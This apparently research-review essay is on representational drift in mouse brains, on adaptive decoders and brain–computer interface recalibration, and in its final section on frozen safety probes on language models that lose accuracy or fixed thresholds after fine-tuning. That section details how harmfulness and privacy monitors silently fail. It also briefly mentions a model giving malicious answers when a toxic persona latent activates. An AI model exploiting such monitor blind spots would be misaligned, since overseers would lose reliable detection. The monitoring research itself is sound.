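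Peters and colleagues take this as a sign that the areas drift together rather than independently. But the correlation is only between amounts of change, so it doesn't show that the visual and motor cortex rotate in matching ways, which could let the connections between them stay the same. All four areas were also in the same microscope image, so slightly poor focus or alignment in a session could have lowered the similarity in all of them, and controlling for behaviour wouldn't rule that out.

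The team didn't test a fixed readout. If the cortical representation rotates, preserved distances don't help a later area with unchanged weights unless its weight vector lies along a direction that the rotation doesn't change.

### Place cells that come and go

Drift became widely known through a finding in CA1, a part of the hippocampus with many place cells. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013) attached tiny microscopes to the heads of four mice and recorded CA1 cells in ten sessions over 45 days as the mice ran back and forth on a familiar 84-cm track. Of the 2,960 cells they identified, about 31% were active in any given session, but only 2.8% were active in all ten.

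Place fields were less persistent than activity. If a cell had a place field in one session, the chance that it had one again was about 25% five days later and 15% after 30 days. But when a cell had a field on both days, the field was generally in the same spot. The median shift was 3.5 cm, while a typical field was 24 cm wide.

So a CA1 cell on this track was usually either silent or right, and, as with the parietal decoder, silent cells do less harm than cells whose signals reverse. A decoder trained on data from 30 days earlier still estimated the mouse's position with a median error of about 13 cm or less. But for each pair of days, Ziv and colleagues gave the decoder only the cells that had place fields on both. A brain area reading these cells, or a monitor fixed at the start, wouldn't have information about which cells to ignore.

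Other experiments differ on how often place fields move. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* (2015), about 7% of cells were active on all days, and cells with a field on several days typically kept its location, as in Ziv's mice. But *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment* reports that many recurring place cells had fields in new locations within eight days. A 2026 conference abstract, *Drift and stability in memory-related activity of hippocampal neurons*, describes position decoders that were accurate within a session but failed across days. A fixed decoder should lose much more accuracy when fields move than when cells fall silent, because cells whose fields have moved indicate the wrong position.

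Some fields also last a long time. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, trained mice in mazes so complex that most place cells had several fields each. In one maze, 352 fields stayed active in every session for at least 40 days, and 91 for at least 50. Fields of the same cell could have very different lifespans. A field became more likely to be active in the next session after an active one, and less likely after an inactive one. A cell may therefore keep one trigger for weeks while gaining and losing others.

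### Drift that leaves context readable

Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022) asked in *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* whether drift disturbs what CA1 encodes about the animal's surroundings. They recorded from five mice on 32 days in enclosures of six shapes. Two shapes were familiar to the mice, and the other four were intermediate between them. The mice visited one shape per session and went through the whole sequence five times.

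The activity maps grew less similar as more days passed between sessions, in both the familiar and the intermediate shapes. To compare this change with the effect of shape, the researchers plotted all of each mouse's sessions as points on a plane, with similar sessions close together. One direction on the plane separated the two groups of shapes, and another followed the passage of time. The angle between these two directions was close to 90° in every mouse, ranging from 84.7° to 99.7°.

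Such a plane is only a summary. The method preserves the order of the similarities rather than their size, and 90° on the plane doesn't establish that w·d = 0 in the space of neurons. The researchers' other test is more direct. They used six consecutive sessions, one for each shape, as templates, then compared a session from another time with all six and guessed its shape from the best match. The guesses stayed about as accurate when 19 or more days separated the session from the templates, even though the best match became weaker.

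An early readout did keep working, but it only had to pick the best-matching template. If the correct template's match falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while a wrong one's falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the correct one is still the better match. A detector that raises an alarm above 0.5 would have stopped working. Similarly, after fine-tuning, frozen probes often kept their rankings while their thresholds stopped working.

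The team also simulated three kinds of drift, and only the kind that depended on time but not on the enclosure reproduced their results. Such drift resembles the uniform offset that some researchers see in preference training. A shift that is the same for every input cancels out when a reader compares inputs. The six enclosure shapes were closely related, though, and drift may be less uniform across places that have little in common.

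### Whether the drift is real

Many neuroscientists at first thought drift was an experimental error. An electrode can slip and record a neighbouring cell, and so can a microscope that is slightly misaligned from one week to the next. Surgery and the glowing protein used for imaging may also damage tissue. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022), in *Representational drift*, reply that recordings with electrodes and microscopes show similar rates of drift, although the two methods should damage tissue in different ways. The rate is also often constant over weeks, which doesn't fit a reaction to a single operation.

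The most convincing reply to the problem of mistaken identity comes from the visual cortex. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, showed 12 mice the same moving stripes and the same 30-second film once a week for five to seven weeks. Responses to the stripes were highly stable, and 96% of the cells tuned to the stripes' angle kept their preferred angle to within one step of the 12 angles shown. Responses to the film drifted, with individual peaks appearing and disappearing.

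This was also true of cells that responded to both stimuli. If the microscope had been filming a different cell, the response to the stripes should have changed too. The difference between the two stimuli was small or absent in three of the mice, but it appeared again in four others that had a gentler operation.

Someone who tested these neurons only with stripes would have concluded that their tuning was fixed. A feature in a language model could likewise keep its triggers on one kind of text and change them on another, so testing for drift requires more than one kind of text.

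GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, answered the objection differently, by reducing the drift. They inhibited cells in the dentate gyrus, which lies upstream of CA1, while mice repeatedly visited familiar virtual environments, and drift in CA1 became markedly smaller. If the drift came from the microscope slipping, it's hard to see why inhibiting cells in another area would reduce it.

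Unnoticed changes in behaviour are harder to rule out, because live recordings can't cover everything an animal senses and does. A mouse that runs a little faster or looks at a different wall receives different input, and its neurons may be responding to that input as they always did. According to *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025), Sadeh and Clopath argued in 2022 that such variability underlies much of the drift in recordings from the mouse visual cortex. The paper also cites hippocampal recordings from freely flying bats, in which differences in behaviour could account for the apparent drift, meaning the code itself could have been stable.

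Driscoll's and Peters's teams both tried to correct statistically for behaviour, and most of the drift remained. In Peters's mice, the correction raised the time that correlations took to decay only from 9.5 to 11.4 sessions. But it accounts only for the behaviour they measured. The mice's task had also changed slightly, because the reward moved from the left of the maze to the right after the tenth session.

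In *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025), Climer, Davoudi and colleagues used multisensory virtual reality to present mice with almost the same surroundings each day. Place representations in CA1 still drifted, and the remaining differences in surroundings and behaviour had no detectable influence on the rate of drift. According to the paper's count from six mice, quoted in IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*, 164 of the 391 place cells on the first day (41.9%) had the same place fields on the fifth.

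A count like this needs a baseline, because a weakly tuned cell can pass a statistical test for a place field one day and fail it the next by chance. Driscoll's team compared the two halves of a single session for this reason and found only small changes. Still, if variation in the surroundings were the main cause, a tightly controlled environment should have produced a stable code, and it didn't. The bat recordings therefore seem to show that changes in behaviour can look like drift, but not that they always explain it. Bats and mice may also differ, or the bats' flights may have been more uniform than a mouse's movements in a maze.

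Climer and colleagues found that a cell's excitability, meaning how readily it fires, best predicted its stability, with more excitable cells drifting less. Ziv and colleagues had found no relation between how strongly a cell was active and how often it returned. Their calcium sensor detected bursts of firing well but often missed single spikes, which may have hidden the relation and made some active cells look silent.

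### The vote at Janelia

The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* describes a four-day meeting at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, where about 100 neuroscientists discussed drift. Some attendees considered drift an unavoidable side effect of continued learning, and others considered it a way of encoding information. In a vote before the talks began, five thought it was mostly a measurement artefact or the result of weak statistics, but by the end of the meeting nobody definitely held that view.

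The vote is mainly evidence that the sceptics who came found the data persuasive, since people who travel to a meeting on drift are not a random sample of neuroscientists. Much of the remaining dispute was about the term. David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health objected that researchers were using one name for quite different processes in different systems. He also questioned why anyone should expect neurons to respond in a fixed way, since the brain's job is to adapt.

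The amount of drift varies between brain areas. It is large in the hippocampus, the parietal cortex and the piriform cortex, which processes smells. The Transmitter cites a study of monkeys in which neurons that respond to faces kept their responses for up to a year, and a study of rats in which the motor cortex was stable over long periods. One theory is that areas close to the senses or the muscles have to be reliable, while areas that form new associations benefit from flexibility.

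Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey proposed testing this by measuring several areas in the same animals on the same task. If all the areas drifted equally, drift would look more like an inevitable property of biological networks. Peters and colleagues have now done such an experiment, and the four areas they measured, including the motor cortex, drifted at about the same rate. That counts against the theory, although the earlier findings of a stable motor cortex still need an explanation.

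### What a drifting cell does downstream

A drifting cell resembles a feature whose triggers have changed. To call it trigger drift, researchers would also have to show that the cell's effect on later neurons stayed the same, which they usually don't measure. Driscoll's team tested the effect of parietal activity by inhibiting the whole area, in different mice from the ones they imaged. This shows that the task depends on the area, but not what effect any single cell had before or after its tuning changed. In all these studies, the researchers fitted the decoders to the recordings, and the brain may not read the cells in the same way.

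A cell's effect may well change, because it acts on other neurons through synapses. The review by Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey cites evidence that synaptic connections in the hippocampus can be completely replaced within a month. In the toxicity neurons, by contrast, researchers could compare the output weights directly and found them almost unchanged.

If only the triggers drifted, we would also expect behaviour to change. When the toxic persona latent became active on ordinary questions, the model started to give malicious answers to them. Suppose a parietal cell fires on white trials and pushes the mouse to turn left, but a few weeks later fires on black trials instead. If its effect is the same, it now pushes the mouse left when the correct turn is right.

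The mouse still turns right even though the cell's tuning has changed. Changes in other cells may cancel the cell's effect on the turn, in which case the drift lies in the null space of the downstream readout. Or the cell's connections may have changed along with its tuning, reversing its effect. Recordings of the cell and of the mouse's behaviour fit both explanations. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to activate the cell with the same strength before and after the change and record the response of the neurons that receive its signals.

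## Readouts that follow a changing neural code

If fixed weights eventually fail, as Rule and colleagues concluded, a brain area that reads a drifting code has to adjust its weights. It has very little information to guide the adjustment, because it receives only the activity of other neurons. If a cell that used to fire at the start of a maze has been silent all day, the mouse may not have gone there, or the cell may no longer respond to that place.

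Other cells can help settle the question. If five cells that used to fire together with the silent one were active today, the mouse probably did visit the start of the maze, and the silent cell has changed. If all six were silent, the mouse more likely stayed away. Correlations between neurons can therefore reveal a change in the code even when nobody records where the mouse was. They aren't conclusive, because they also depend on which events occur together in the world. If two sounds that used to occur together no longer do, the cells that respond to them will stop firing together, even though the cells themselves haven't changed.

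### An adaptive decoder with labels on the first day only

Micou and O’Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, built a decoder that uses these correlations. They simulated neurons that respond to a stimulus with a direction φ and a strength r. Neuron i has a preferred direction θᵢ, and when the stimulus lies within 90° of it, the neuron's activity is

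xᵢ = r cos²(θᵢ − φ) + noise

On the first day, the decoder receives both the stimuli and the neural activity, which is enough to estimate every neuron's preferred direction. After that, the preferred directions drift, and the decoder receives only the activity.

Each day's update picks the set of preferred directions θ that maximises

log g(Xₜ, θ) + Σᵢ log f(θᵢ, θ̂ᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here Xₜ is the day's activity and θ̂ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is yesterday's estimate for neuron i. The first term measures how well the proposed directions fit the correlations. Neurons with similar preferred directions tend to fire together, so the correlation between two neurons indicates the angle between their preferred directions. The second term is a *prior*, an assumption about how far a neuron is likely to drift in one day.

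The correlations give only the angles between the neurons' preferred directions, so rotating all of those directions by the same amount, or mirroring them, fits the correlations equally well. The previous day's estimate makes it possible to choose among these solutions.

Suppose yesterday's estimates for three neurons were 0°, 40° and 80°, and today's correlations imply an angle of 40° between the first two and 70° between the last two. The directions 0°, 40° and 110° fit, as do −10°, 30° and 100°, and the mirror image 0°, −40° and −110°. The mirror image would require huge changes in two neurons, so a sensible prior makes it very unlikely. The choice between the other two depends on how neurons drift. Changes of −10°, −10° and +20° are more probable than a single change of 30° if all neurons usually move a little, but less probable if most stay put and a few jump.

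The method also assumes that stimuli stay evenly spread over all directions, because Micou and O'Leary calculated the expected correlations for that case. If an animal began to encounter some directions more often, the correlations would change even without drift, and the update could wrongly shift the neurons' estimated preferences.

### Gradual drift and sudden jumps

Micou and O'Leary compared the two kinds of drift in this example. In the gradual version, every neuron's preferred direction shifts by a small random amount each day. In the sudden version, each neuron has a small chance of jumping to a completely random direction and otherwise keeps its old one.

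To make the comparison fair, they matched the two kinds of drift by how quickly a fixed decoder fails. They counted the days until its average error came within 5% of the 90° expected from guessing, and defined the drift rate as one divided by that number. At a rate of 0.1, either kind of drift makes a fixed decoder fail in ten days.

The adaptive decoders stayed accurate long after the fixed ones had fallen to chance, and they coped better with sudden drift. With little noise, both kinds were easy to follow on the first day. As the noise increased, the errors grew larger under gradual drift, because a small change in tuning looks much like a chance fluctuation, while a jump stands out. (At very high noise, an approximation in the decoder for sudden drift made it worse than a fixed decoder.)

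Each estimate builds on the previous day's, so errors can accumulate. Larger populations kept the decoder accurate for longer, partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of neurons. Ten neurons form 45 pairs, and 100 neurons form 4,950. Redundancy also allows later updates to repair earlier mistakes, especially when drift is sudden. A neuron with a badly wrong estimate looks like one that has suddenly drifted, so the update makes a new estimate for it from the other neurons.

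The three-neuron example suggests another reason why jumps are easier to follow. Under gradual drift, the neurons' random steps rarely cancel exactly, so the whole population turns slightly each day, which the correlations don't reveal. If the daily steps have a standard deviation of 5°, their average over 100 neurons has a standard deviation of 0.5°, and after 100 days the undetected turns typically add up to about 5°. Under sudden drift, the many neurons that haven't moved keep the orientation fixed.

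Slower drift was easier to follow in both versions. But at any given drift rate and population size, sudden drift was easier to follow than the other kind. It was also easier when Micou and O'Leary matched the two kinds by how much each impaired a fixed decoder on the first day.

Micou and O'Leary call the decoder a "best-case benchmark" and don't suggest that the brain performs this calculation. They give the decoder the correct tuning curve, the noise level and the type of drift, none of which a brain area would be given.

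### Jumps in the mouse recordings

If jumps are easier to follow, brains might favour them, particularly in areas that drift quickly. Micou and O'Leary looked for jumps in Driscoll's parietal recordings and in Marks and Goard's recordings of the visual cortex during films. They took pairs of neurons with a correlation of at least 0.5 on the later of two days and calculated how much of it was new:

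ΔC = (C_later − C_earlier) / C_later

A pair scores 0 if it was equally correlated on both days and 1 if it was uncorrelated on the earlier day. Sudden drift produces two separate groups of pairs from the start, one near 0 and one nearer 1. Under gradual drift, the second group emerges from the first, and its scores rise as the interval between sessions grows.

The best fit for both areas was a mixture. Sudden changes had a weight of 73.6% in the parietal cortex, where the neural code drifts over days, and 57.8% in the visual cortex, where it drifts over weeks. Both standard errors were about 8 percentage points.

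The difference is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.127), and it comes from only two areas, in mice doing different things. A gradual change that starts and finishes between two sessions also looks like a jump, and this is more likely to happen where drift is fast. The recordings are better evidence that jumps are common than that they are more common in fast-drifting areas. We can't tell from these data whether any part of the brain uses the jumps.

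### Repair by Hebbian learning and homeostasis

Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, asked whether known kinds of brain plasticity could repair a readout without labels. They simulated 100 encoding cells that represent an animal's location on a circular track. Each cell fires around the location where its input is strongest. The synapses onto these cells change in small random steps, but a cell's preferred location tends to stay the same for days and then jump when the input at another location becomes stronger.

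A readout cell sums the encoding cells' activity x with weights w, and initially fires at one location on a track. Rule and O'Leary changed the encoding cells' tuning one cell at a time, 200 times, enough to replace the whole code twice. With fixed weights, the readout's response faded but its preferred location stayed the same. The changed cells were tuned to locations scattered over the track, so they rarely combined to drive the readout at a new place.

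They then added *homeostatic plasticity*, which keeps a cell's average activity and its variability close to a target. The readout cell made up for the weaker input by becoming more sensitive. This worked for small drift, but once a substantial fraction of the inputs had changed, the extra sensitivity amplified whichever location had the strongest input, and the readout moved there.

*Hebbian learning* strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Rule and O'Leary combined it with homeostasis in one rule:

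Δw ∝ δ(⟨x y⟩ − w) − ρw

Here y is the readout's activity, ⟨x y⟩ is the product of y and each input, averaged over all locations, and ρ is a slow decay. The factor δ measures how far the readout's variability has fallen below its target, so the readout learns mainly when drift has weakened its response.

Suppose ten encoding cells, each with a weight of 1, drive the readout at its preferred location. One of them switches to another part of the track, and a new cell, with a weight of 0, starts firing at the preferred location. The total drive there falls from 10 to 9, which makes δ positive. The readout still fires mostly at that location, so the new cell is active at the same time and its weight grows. The cell that switched is now active when the readout is nearly silent, so its weight shrinks. The drive recovers, but a slightly different set of cells supplies it. In effect, the readout's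 own output serves as the label. With this rule, the readout kept its preferred location through both replacements of the code.

The rule fails over longer periods because Hebbian learning favours the locations that cause the most variation among the encoding cells, so the readout cells gradually lose their original tuning. Rule and O'Leary first made the readout cells compete by dividing each one's activity by the population average. The cells then continued to cover the whole track, but they could still swap locations.

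Next they added feedback from prediction errors. The readout cells have fixed connections among themselves, which store the patterns of activity that went together before the drift. These connections turn the population's internal state z into a prediction ŷ of its activity, and the difference from the estimate y_f that arrives from the encoding cells corrects the state:

τ dz/dt = −z + A(y_f − ŷ)

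The matrix A is the covariance of the readout cells' inputs before the drift. It amplifies errors along the patterns that encode location and lets other disturbances fade. This feedback made the readout more stable in simulations long enough for the code to be replaced ten times. With it, the readout could also tolerate random changes of about 8% a day in its own connections, while the simpler versions had trouble with much more than 1%.

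But this kind of feedback compares the activity with a stored model rather than with the world. In Micou and O'Leary's simulation of a circular track, the whole code can slowly rotate without producing an error. Driscoll's T-shaped maze lacks this rotational symmetry, so a code for it isn't vulnerable to the same problem. The stored model also must not drift, and the brain must reactivate it often enough, through rehearsal or replay, to catch errors while they are small.

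Errors in behaviour would be a better check. A mouse that turns the wrong way gets no reward, and earlier models used such signals to retrain the readout. Artificial networks are a rough analogy. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on a series of tasks while mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks. Accuracy on those earlier tasks stayed high even though the internal code drifted. Penalising changes to the old code reduced the drift but made the networks worse at learning new tasks.

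Nobody has shown that brains repair their readouts in the way Rule and O'Leary propose. *Learning continually with representational drift*, a 2025 review by van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, notes that the lateral septum, which receives signals from the hippocampus, has a comparatively stable code. Continual repair could explain this stability, but so could averaging over many redundant inputs. Repair might even help cause drift. In a model by Eppler and colleagues, described in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, random changes in synapses and the Hebbian plasticity that compensates for them can together produce drift.

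### Brain–computer interfaces

Repair is easier to test when the readout is a computer program, because engineers can run a frozen copy next to the updated one. In an intracortical brain–computer interface, electrodes record from the motor cortex while a paralysed person tries to move, and a decoder turns the activity into cursor movements or text. The recorded signals change partly because the electrodes shift and deteriorate, so a failing decoder alone is not evidence of representational drift. Engineers usually retrain the decoder on data from a session with known targets, which interrupts the person's use of the device.

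*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 73 sessions over five years with T5, a man with a spinal cord injury. Within one or two weeks, changes in the electrodes' average activity typically pushed the cursor off course so strongly that control became almost impossible. Subtracting the new averages corrects this, but changes in tuning are harder to correct. The median angle between the weights of separately trained decoders was 41° when they were trained in the same session and 71° when they were trained one or two weeks apart.

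Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, proposed realigning neural activity without labels. Their method finds the few dimensions that contain most of the shared activity on each of two days, then rotates the later day's dimensions onto the earlier day's so the old decoder can still be used. An earlier test in monkeys lasted five days.

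Wilson and colleagues instead inferred the labels from the cursor's path. If the cursor moves steadily towards one corner of the screen, the user is probably aiming at something there. Their method, PRI-T, calculates the most likely sequence of targets and how certain each one is, then retrains the decoder on them. An older method, RTI, uses only the moments when the user selects something.

When the changes between two of T5's sessions were moderate, realignment and PRI-T both achieved about 90% of the performance of retraining with true labels. Both failed when the tuning had rotated by about 90° or more. The team therefore simulated 60 days of use and compared one large correction with a series of daily ones. The table gives the average time the simulated user needed to reach a target on day 60.

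| Method | Correcting directly from day 0 | Correcting day by day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed decoder | 9.57 s | – |
| Realignment | 8.58 s | about twice the time with true labels |
| RTI | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |
| Retraining with true labels | 1.54 s | – |

Small steps helped every method, but realignment still fell behind. Each daily rotation is slightly wrong, and the errors accumulate as the rotations are combined. Inferring the targets can remove old errors because the user sees the cursor going off course and steers it back. Even with a poor decoder, the corrected path eventually leads to the target, which gives information about the user's intention that the neural activity alone doesn't contain.

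T5 then used the decoders over 28 days. PRI-T consistently outperformed both realignment and a fixed decoder with corrected averages. T5 took an average of 6.83 seconds per target with the fixed decoder on day 14 but 3.61 seconds on day 28, apparently because the neural activity had moved back towards its original pattern. Real drift may therefore be less steady than the simulated drift, and a fixed decoder that works well after a month may have worked poorly earlier.

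The longest comparison with a frozen decoder also involved T5. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked him to copy sentences by attempting to handwrite them in 15 sessions over 403 days. After each sentence, a language model corrected the decoded text, and the system retrained the decoder using the corrected text as the label, never the sentence on the screen. Both decoders had the language model's help in producing their final text, but the frozen one got 26.51% of words wrong, compared with 6.16% for the updated one.

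In a reanalysis of part of the data, the improvement came from retraining on the language model's labels, which cut the word error rate from 23.15% to 3.68%. True labels would have cut it to 2.05%. Realignment only reduced it to 23.03%, perhaps because handwriting involves more dimensions of activity than moving a cursor. When the team retrained on the raw decoded text instead of the corrected text, the character error rate was 19.22% rather than 4.80%.

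This decoder thus relies on the language model's knowledge of English to stay calibrated, which brings back the ambiguity between a changed world and a changed code. T5 copied ordinary published sentences, but if a user wrote an unusual name or a password, the language model might replace it with something more likely, and the decoder would then train on the wrong text.

Continual recalibration has since been used in daily life. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used a speech decoder at home for 19 months while it recalibrated in the background. He rated 92% of 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected himself. The study reports no comparison with a frozen decoder, and the team upgraded the system several times, so the result doesn't show how much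 the recalibration contributed.

Neural activity alone may be enough to show when a decoder needs attention. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (2024) describes a way to measure changes in that activity without labels. With fixed decoders, the measure correlated with cursor performance at 0.93 over 142 days in one person and 0.72 over 28 days in another.

### How much can change between updates

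All these methods use what has stayed the same since the last update to identify what has changed. In the example with ten inputs, suppose one input moves away each day and another cell replaces it. After ten days all the original inputs have gone, but each day the other nine kept the readout firing at its old location while the new input gained weight. If all ten had moved overnight, the final code could be identical, but the readout would have been silent at its old location, so the new inputs would have had no readout activity to correlate with.

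Micou and O'Leary's decoder has the same limit. If neurons' tuning can change arbitrarily in one day, yesterday's estimates can no longer distinguish a solution from its rotations and mirror images. PRI-T needs a cursor that the user can still roughly steer, and Fan's method needs text that is still close enough to English for a language model to correct. How long a gap a method can tolerate depends on how much outside information it has. Fan's decoder recovered even after long breaks in use, usually within about ten sentences.

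Slow change is not enough for a readout to follow the code if all the neurons change together, because a shared rotation can go undetected however small its daily steps are. Slow change also doesn't help a readout that misses the intermediate steps. A team that has a language model only from before and after fine-tuning has to account for the whole change at once, even if each training step changed the activations very little.

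## Frozen probes on updated language models

A developer who updates a language model can keep the old version and run the same prompts through both. This makes it fairly easy to measure how much worse a frozen probe performs after the update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan measured this for two chat models, four monitors and twelve kinds of update.

The models were Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each monitor is a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the formatted prompt. The harmfulness probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, the privacy probe detects personal information, and the high-stakes probe separates synthetic prompts about serious situations from prompts about minor ones on the same topics. The fourth monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan calls it refusal-compliance, although its labels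 describe the prompts and not the model's replies.

Five of the updates use *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The other seven use LoRA, which trains a small set of added matrices called an adapter. Three adapters were trained on general instructions, refusals, and examples of removing personal information, respectively. Duan tested each one both as an add-on and merged into the weights, which makes six updates. The seventh uses QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, in this case on refusals.

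At each of six layers, Duan trained five probes on different samples of the training data. The full grid would have 2,880 cells, but three kinds of quantization were unavailable for Gemma, which leaves 2,520. Every probe started with an AUROC of at least 0.75. A cell counts as a *big drop* if the frozen probe's AUROC falls by at least 0.05, and as an *operational failure* if the AUROC ends below 0.70.

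| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

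Fine-tuning accounts for 752 of the 768 big drops. According to Duan, this is because engineers design quantization to preserve what a model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, the rate of big drops stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

The exact percentages are less certain. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight adapters, four per model, so they are far from independent. Merging an adapter changes only the rounding, so the merged row is more a check on the software than additional evidence. Other training data could easily give a rate well above or below 43%.

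### Which monitors lose most

Big drops occurred in 57.1% of privacy cells, 35.9% of harmfulness cells, 21.0% of high-stakes cells and 7.9% of refusal-compliance cells. These figures include the quantized versions, which did little harm to the probes. For the fine-tuned versions alone, the share of privacy cells with a big drop works out from the counts to between 82% and 86%.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of updates, since some of the adapters trained the models to handle personal information differently. Duan also suggests that fine-tuning can displace a fine detail, such as the presence of a phone number, more easily than a broad property such as harmfulness. The privacy probes also started closer to the 0.70 line, at a median of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for refusal-compliance.

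The stability of the refusal-compliance probe may not generalize. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on the same dataset, XSTest, and then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and 7B on refusals. The frozen probes lost between 0.048 and 0.098 AUROC, averaged over layers, whereas Duan's median loss for this monitor was 0.005 over all updates. These results don't contradict each other, because a median can hide large losses at a few layers and the models were updated on different data. Still, a team shouldn't exempt refusal probes from retesting.

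A small fall in AUROC can also hide a larger practical loss. For the high-stakes probe, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the share of positives it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. (This number is rough, because a test set has at most about 150 negatives, and 1% of that is one or two prompts.)

### Why the loss looks like direction drift

If fine-tuning had moved every activation by the same vector δ, every probe score would have changed by w·δ, and the ranking and AUROC would have stayed the same. The large drops in AUROC must therefore come from changes that differ between inputs, unlike the uniform offset that some researchers see in preference training.

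An old probe may fail because fine-tuning erased the information from the activations, or because the information is now in a form the probe can't detect. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, if a probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, a new probe would reach about 0.947. No new linear probe could do that if the information were gone, so this is direction drift in the sense used here.

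The retrained probes in this test could also have lost accuracy. That happened in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), where training removed content from the model's activations.

However, recovery doesn't prove that the concept's direction rotated. Fine-tuning might have added unrelated variation along w, which a new probe would learn to subtract, as Fisher's discriminant does. The new probe might also use a different cue that correlates with the same labels.

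### Realignment without labels

Retraining a probe requires labelled examples, which can be expensive or sensitive. Duan's cheaper repair needs only unlabelled prompts and a copy of the old model:

1. Run a set of prompts, none of them from the test set, through both models. For each prompt i, record the old activation hᵢ and the new activation hᵢ′ at the monitored layer.
2. Fit a matrix M that maps the new activations back to the old ones, so that M hᵢ′ ≈ hᵢ. Each combination of model, update and layer gets its own matrix.
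3. For every later input, compute the new activation h′, multiply it by M, and apply the frozen probe to the result.

Duan doesn't name a method for fitting the matrix, as Shire and Kim point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They tried two. Ridge regression minimises

Σᵢ |M hᵢ′ − hᵢ|² + λ|M|²

where λ penalises large entries in M. The Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections.

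The realigned score can also be written as

w·(M h′) = (Mᵀw)·h′

so realignment is equivalent to giving the probe new weights, Mᵀw. If fine-tuning had simply rotated all activations by R, the right matrix would be M = Rᵀ and the new weights would be Rw, the same correction that rescued the rotated readout in the neuroscience example. The pairs make this much easier than adaptive decoding in an animal, where the decoder has to infer the change from correlations.

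A rotation isn't always enough to restore a frozen probe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, probes on a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. A rotation corrected about half of the drift, and full recovery required a further, non-rotational change in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells and compared it with more expensive repairs, up to full retraining. Of these, 105 didn't need a repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the typical recovery was much better. The privacy probes returned to 0.853–0.861 (0.855 before the updates) and the harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958 (0.951 before). Realignment with shuffled pairs or random rotations made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on matching each prompt's two activations correctly.

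Bakker and Louizos tried to build a probe that needs no repair after the model is updated. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called *anchors*, and train the probe on those angles. With six layers combined, the probe's AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.042 on the 3B model after the refusal training.

The main results used the anchors' old activations, and recomputing them in the updated model didn't consistently help. This makes it less likely that the method works because angles stay the same when everything rotates together. On the 7B model, a version that read one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers.

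### Rankings survive while thresholds fail

Duan reports that no cell needed its scores recalibrated, but this is little evidence about thresholds. Duan judged repair by AUROC, which the usual kind of calibration can't change because it rescales scores without reordering them.

Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze the probes and thresholds through 16 updates between publicly released models. Because some models and datasets appear more than once, there are 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and all 18 comparisons would have passed Duan's criteria.

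The case where false alarms fell is more worrying for safety. When Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the frozen probe's detection rate for harmful prompts dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed the drop in detection.

A small change in the scores of harmless prompts can greatly increase the share that a fixed threshold flags. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the prompts. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the same threshold flags about 6.4%. The ranking of prompts can stay almost the same if the scores of harmful prompts shift along with those of harmless ones.

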